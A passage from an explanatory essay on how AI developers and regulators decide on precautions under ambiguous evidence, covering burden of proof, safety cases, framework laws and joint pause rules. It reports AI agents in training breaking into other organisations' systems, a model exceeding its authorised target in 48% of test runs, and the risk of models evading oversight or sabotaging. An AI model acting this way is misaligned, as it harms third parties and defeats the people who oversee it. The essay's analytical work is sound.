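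| | | OpenAI pauses frontier training for 11 days (September 2026) |
| | | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (autumn 2026) |

Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in 2026. This was probably a high-cost precaution, but its cost and the evidence behind it are harder to judge.

If developers never take burdensome precautions on ambiguous evidence, the top right of the table should contain only refusals and retreats. It contains one retreat, by Anthropic, and one burdensome precaution, by OpenAI, which restricted work on Astra when it had only preliminary results and some expert assessments. The strict form of the hypothesis is therefore false.

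The August decision is a weak counterexample, though. OpenAI made it weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and cited both the incident and the doubts about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Without the break-in, it might have chosen milder restrictions. It could also expect an answer about Astra fairly soon, because cyber tests are quick. A company facing the same doubt in biology might have to keep its restrictions in place for years.

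The other burdensome precautions were based on stronger evidence. Both training pauses followed real incidents, although OpenAI also cited its doubts about Astra as a reason for the first. OpenAI seems to have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own test results. By contrast, all five of the easy precautions taken on ambiguous evidence rested on some form of "cannot rule out". Developers do seem to want better evidence before they take more burdensome precautions, but a sensible decision-maker would too.

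The sample is too small to conclude much more. Of the seven decisions in the top row, only Anthropic's was a retreat. If cost made no difference, that retreat would have a two-in-seven (29%) chance of falling in the high-cost column (author's calculation). This calculation also assumes the seven decisions were independent, although three companies made all of them and watched each other closely.

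The table also leaves out most decisions to do nothing, because companies seldom announce them. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 without treating it as High in biology, although it scored about as well as models that later got the label. OpenAI may have considered the evidence weaker at the time, or it may not have had the safeguards ready. If the second explanation is right, o3 supports the hypothesis. The table could be missing many similar cases.

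### Reputation, law and repair

A reputation for safety can be good for business. When OpenAI launched Astra, it advertised it as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model. It also reported results from a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI had just had to admit to a break-in, so it had an obvious commercial reason to publish this result.

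If customers reward a company for taking a precaution, the gain in reputation could offset some of what the company loses by taking it. This explains the publicity around OpenAI's pauses fairly well. It explains Anthropic's rewrite less well, because the rewrite was bound to attract criticism from people who had admired the old promise.

The new laws on safety frameworks create legal exposure that could give companies a reason to keep the promises they publish, but also a reason to promise less. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would fit the second motive, since it replaced some commitments with public goals. However, Anthropic did not cite legal exposure as a reason for the change, and it handles its legal duties in separate documents. The laws also can't explain much of what happened in the summer of 2025, before California's took effect.

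After the break-ins, OpenAI had a more immediate problem than complying with a framework. Its agents had entered other people's systems without permission, and by October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Continuing with the same training setup would have risked further victims and made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it had been careful. It paused partly to repair a system that had already failed, so the pauses are weaker evidence of how it would treat a danger that hadn't yet caused any trouble.

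More than one of these motives could have been at work, and the public statements don't show which ones were. A better test would be whether the company accepts a long and expensive delay on uncertain evidence, when no recent incident has pressured it to act. Anthropic may face that choice now that it has determined that it met its AI research threshold. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level had better protections. OpenAI's claims about automated research make the first condition hard to meet, and there is little public evidence for the second. The policy therefore probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay, though it could still choose to.

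## Who has to prove what: company rules, laws and joint decisions

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it made the decision independently of any security incident. Its policy probably didn't require the delay, so another company with the same evidence could have continued pretraining. When a rule does apply, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof, because that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

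### The same evidence, two decisions

The rule for when a safeguard is worth its cost becomes simpler if the safeguard would prevent the harm entirely. A developer should then act when

chance of harm × size of harm > cost of acting

Suppose a model might cause $10 billion of harm, and $300 million of safeguards would prevent it. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of harm is above 3%, because 3% of $10 billion is $300 million. The table shows what happens under two default rules when tests can only narrow that chance to a range. All the numbers are invented.

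| Chance of harm, according to the tests | Developer must show it is below 3% | Objectors must show it is above 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | Release without safeguards | Release without safeguards |
| 1% to 10% | Add safeguards | Release without safeguards |
| 4% to 10% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |

The burden of proof matters only in the middle row, where the range includes 3% and neither side can prove its case. Someone with a single best guess, say 4%, could do the multiplication and add the safeguards. But executives, regulators and critics will have different best guesses, and a default rule lets them decide without agreeing on a number.

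A rule also needs a standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence has to be. A developer might be able to show that the chance is probably below 3%, but not show this with 95% confidence. A stricter standard is harder to meet for whoever has the burden of proof.

Anthropic took on the burden of proof in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below its thresholds. OpenAI took a similar step in December 2025, when it began to assume, for planning purposes, that new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025).

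### Where the calculation breaks down

For many AI risks, nobody knows the probability even roughly. Suppose a disaster would cause $200 billion in harm, and its probability could be anywhere from one in a million to one in ten. The expected harm is then between $200,000 and $20 billion, a range so wide that a rule based on expected harm can justify almost any decision.

Companies can respond to ambiguous evidence by concentrating on risks they can measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes measurability one of five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks, among others, in a separate research category while it worked on better tests. This is practical, but a risk that is hard to measure can still be large.

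The rule also leaves out the option of waiting, which is valuable when a harm can't be undone. Suppose the chance of the $10 billion harm is 2%. The expected harm is then $200 million, less than the $300 million cost of the safeguards, so under the rule the developer would release the model without them. But suppose a six-month delay would cost $50 million and allow a test that showed for certain whether the model was dangerous. The developer would then pay for safeguards only if the model needed them, so the expected total would be $50 million + 2% × $300 million, or $56 million, much less than the expected cost of releasing the model immediately, with or without safeguards.

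That argument depends on whether more testing would help settle the question. If six months of work would leave it as open as before, the delay costs $50 million and achieves nothing. Waiting is therefore easier to justify in cybersecurity, where OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra in under a month, than in biology.

The decision may also harm people who have no say in it. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion harm, spending $300 million on safeguards is worthwhile to it only when the chance of that harm is above 30%, rather than 3%. A company can also restrict too much. If it blocks biology questions to protect itself, it may give little weight to the biologists who lose a useful tool, or to patients who might have benefited from their work.

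### What companies and governments require

The main company policies and laws differ in what a developer must show before release, but under most of them the developer is the first to judge its own evidence.

| Rule | What the developer needs before release | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | An internal risk assessment; a published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already covered | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
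| OpenAI's framework | Sufficient safeguards if the model is at High or Critical | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A safety case if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level | An internal governance body |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A report to the AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable, usually with outside testing | The company first; the AI Office can intervene |
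| California's SB 53 | A published report that summarises the risk assessment | The company; the attorney general can sue over violations |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published safety framework | The company, under a state oversight office |
| US drug approval | Substantial evidence that the drug is safe and effective | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most detailed provisions for outside review. Its reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly unredacted risk report and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgments were right. The company thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers have to make a case for safety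 and whether each case is good enough.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks, and seven got zero for internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision.

The EU comes closest to placing the burden of proof on developers by law. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause large-scale harm. Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice. Those that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. However, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The office can demand information, impose fines and, in serious cases,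 have a model withdrawn. Companies also consider whether to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

California requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage risk, but it doesn't require them to prove that their models are safe. Developers count as large if their annual revenue is above $500 million. They must publish a framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to hire any. A company that publishes an inconclusive assessment can still release the model if its own framework allows it. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as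 violating a framework. Violations are also harder to prove when the framework is vague.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, with a requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Even the original ban would have left open who had to prove that a risk was unreasonable.

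These laws mostly concern released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU law, also applies to models used only inside the company in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) by Lehane, its head of global affairs. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

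### How drug approval differs

US drug law shows how much a default can matter. Under a 1938 law, a drug maker had to submit evidence of safety to the FDA, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The next year Congress changed the default and required makers to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug.

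A drug maker can meet this burden because it can test the drug on volunteers, starting with small doses, but nobody can run an equivalent trial for a biological weapon. The FDA also requires only good evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, not proof that the drug is harmless. A general-purpose AI model has too many uses for anyone to test them all. Drug trials usually take years, and if an AI review took that long, several newer models would have replaced the one under review. Delaying a good drug also harms the patients who need it, which is why critics have long accused the FDA of being too slow.

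### Safety cases

Some researchers and companies want to borrow the safety case, a more flexible tool, from aviation and nuclear power. It is the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind already requires for a model at a Critical Capability Level. Anthropic has sketched what safety cases might look like for AI, and thought a full one could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

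*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three parts: a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. The claim might be that a model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. The evidence might be that novices who used the model failed a planning test. The argument might be that anyone able to make the virus with the model's help would have passed the test. Writing the argument down makes the weak point visible, because a reviewer can accept the test results and still reject the argument.

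Safety cases suit aeroplanes better than language models. Engineers design an aeroplane to a specification, know many of the ways it can fail, and can freeze the design after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, often have no agreed standard to compare it with, and keep changing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future models with more dangerous abilities, and that developers and regulators needed more capacity to review safety cases.

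On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover how a developer trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. They don't cover use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

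OpenAI also proposed a default under which several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the training run, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If each of three managers had a 40% chance of rejecting an ambiguous case, and they decided independently, at least one would reject it 78% of the time (author's calculation, with invented numbers). But the managers all work for the company that wants to train the model, so they may share reasons to approve it. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the plan would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but wasn't sure it would be enough. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases.

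A badly reviewed safety case can create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people responsible had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years.

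### Who should have the burden

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they have the information. Outsiders can't inspect a model's training, run the version without refusals, or see the results that the company redacted. The burden also affects how much evidence anyone gathers. A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to look for danger if critics must prove it, but has a reason to pay for good tests if it must show that the model is safe.

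Waiting for proof may also allow harm that can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Stelling and colleagues add that industries such as aviation learned from accidents, but that some AI disasters could be too large for that approach to work.

No major AI policy requires developers to prove with certainty that a model is safe. Opponents of putting the burden of proof on developers argue that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. This is a good objection to demanding certainty, and Anthropic has written that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, developers would instead need a "strong argument", and the burden would grow with the risk. While sabotage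 by an AI system is only plausible, a fairly simple argument that the model isn't capable of it may be enough. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would need more evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's controls.

Sceptics also think that repeated failure to find harm should count as some evidence against the danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of concerns about misuse. It released the full version that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Other warnings have since come and faded, and no AI-assisted biological attack has caused mass casualties.

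The sceptics are right that the absence of a visible disaster so far is evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current models are dangerous, and that dangerous models would have a 20% chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After three years without one, the chance that the models are dangerous falls to about 5% (author's calculation, with invented numbers). But the record covers older, weaker models, and companies have had safeguards on their strongest models since 2025, so the absence of disasters may be partly due to the precautions that sceptics want to drop. The Nimrod aircraft's long record of safe flights was also evidence of safety, but people gave it too much weight.

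The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for better evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives, and it may be too late for some measures to work.

David Collingridge described an earlier version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct, and continuing to look for signs that they are wrong.

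That is a good reason to vary the burden of proof by how easily a decision can be reversed. A developer should have to show much more before it publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model to a few vetted customers whose access it can cut off. Safeguards that a company can later remove also need less evidence than a permanent ban. But a temporary safeguard is easy to correct only if someone reviews it, and Anthropic never published a final verdict on whether Claude Opus 4 needed its provisional safeguards.

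### Why joint decisions are harder

A single company can stop training because its chief executive is worried, but a group of companies or governments that has agreed to pause when a model becomes dangerous must first agree that this has happened. Anthropic has found that uncertainty about its models made it harder to persuade others to act.

The group's voting rule makes a large difference when evidence is ambiguous. Suppose each of five parties independently has a 60% chance of deciding that ambiguous evidence justifies a pause, and a 99% chance when the evidence is clear (both numbers are invented).

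| Rule | Chance of a pause, ambiguous evidence | Chance of a pause, clear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 60% | 99% |
| All five must agree to pause | 8% | 95% |
| Three of the five must agree to pause | 68% | Over 99% |
| They pause unless all five agree to continue | 99% | Over 99% |

Real parties would talk and share some evidence, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and the differences would be smaller. A company that is behind has more to gain from a pause than the leader does, so each may suspect the other of reading unclear results in its own favour. Much of the evidence is secret, and a party that stops can't easily tell whether the others have stopped too. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

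The last row of the table shows the advantage of a reversed default, but this rule can also cause false alarms. If the evidence is so weak that each party has only a 10% chance of wanting a pause, the five would still pause 41% of the time (author's calculation). A deadline would limit the harm from these false alarms, for example by ending the pause after 60 days unless a majority renewed it.

Governments have used a reversed default before. In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear agreement. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned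 a month later. The reversed default produced a decision, but Russia and China refused to recognise it.

Automatic triggers can remove some of the argument over whether to pause. In OpenAI's own training and testing, staff who receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). They don't have to prove that anything is wrong. This works partly because a short pause in one activity disrupts little. An industry-wide pause would disrupt far more, so companies would fight harder over the measurement that triggered it.

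On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay earlier that month by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI favours measuring progress with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score means better prediction. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

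According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 10. If another splits it into 200 and predicts the whole passage equally well, its perplexity is √10, or about 3.2 (author's calculation). Companies could correct for this by measuring predictions per character, but perplexity also misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

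Even with a good measure, a rule for when to pause AI development has to specify how to treat uncertainty. METR's best guess was that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A rule to pause once the top of the range passed 2 would already have taken effect, while a rule to wait until the bottom passed 2 would not.

Someone also has to judge whether a developer has met the conditions. A judge chosen before any dispute begins would prevent each company from ruling on its own case, but would need access to confidential evidence and the power to enforce decisions. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Song and colleagues think even competitors could gain from cooperating on risk thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.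 Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its recommended security levels would be of limited use to society unless the whole field adopted them. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce its thresholds and what role governments would have.
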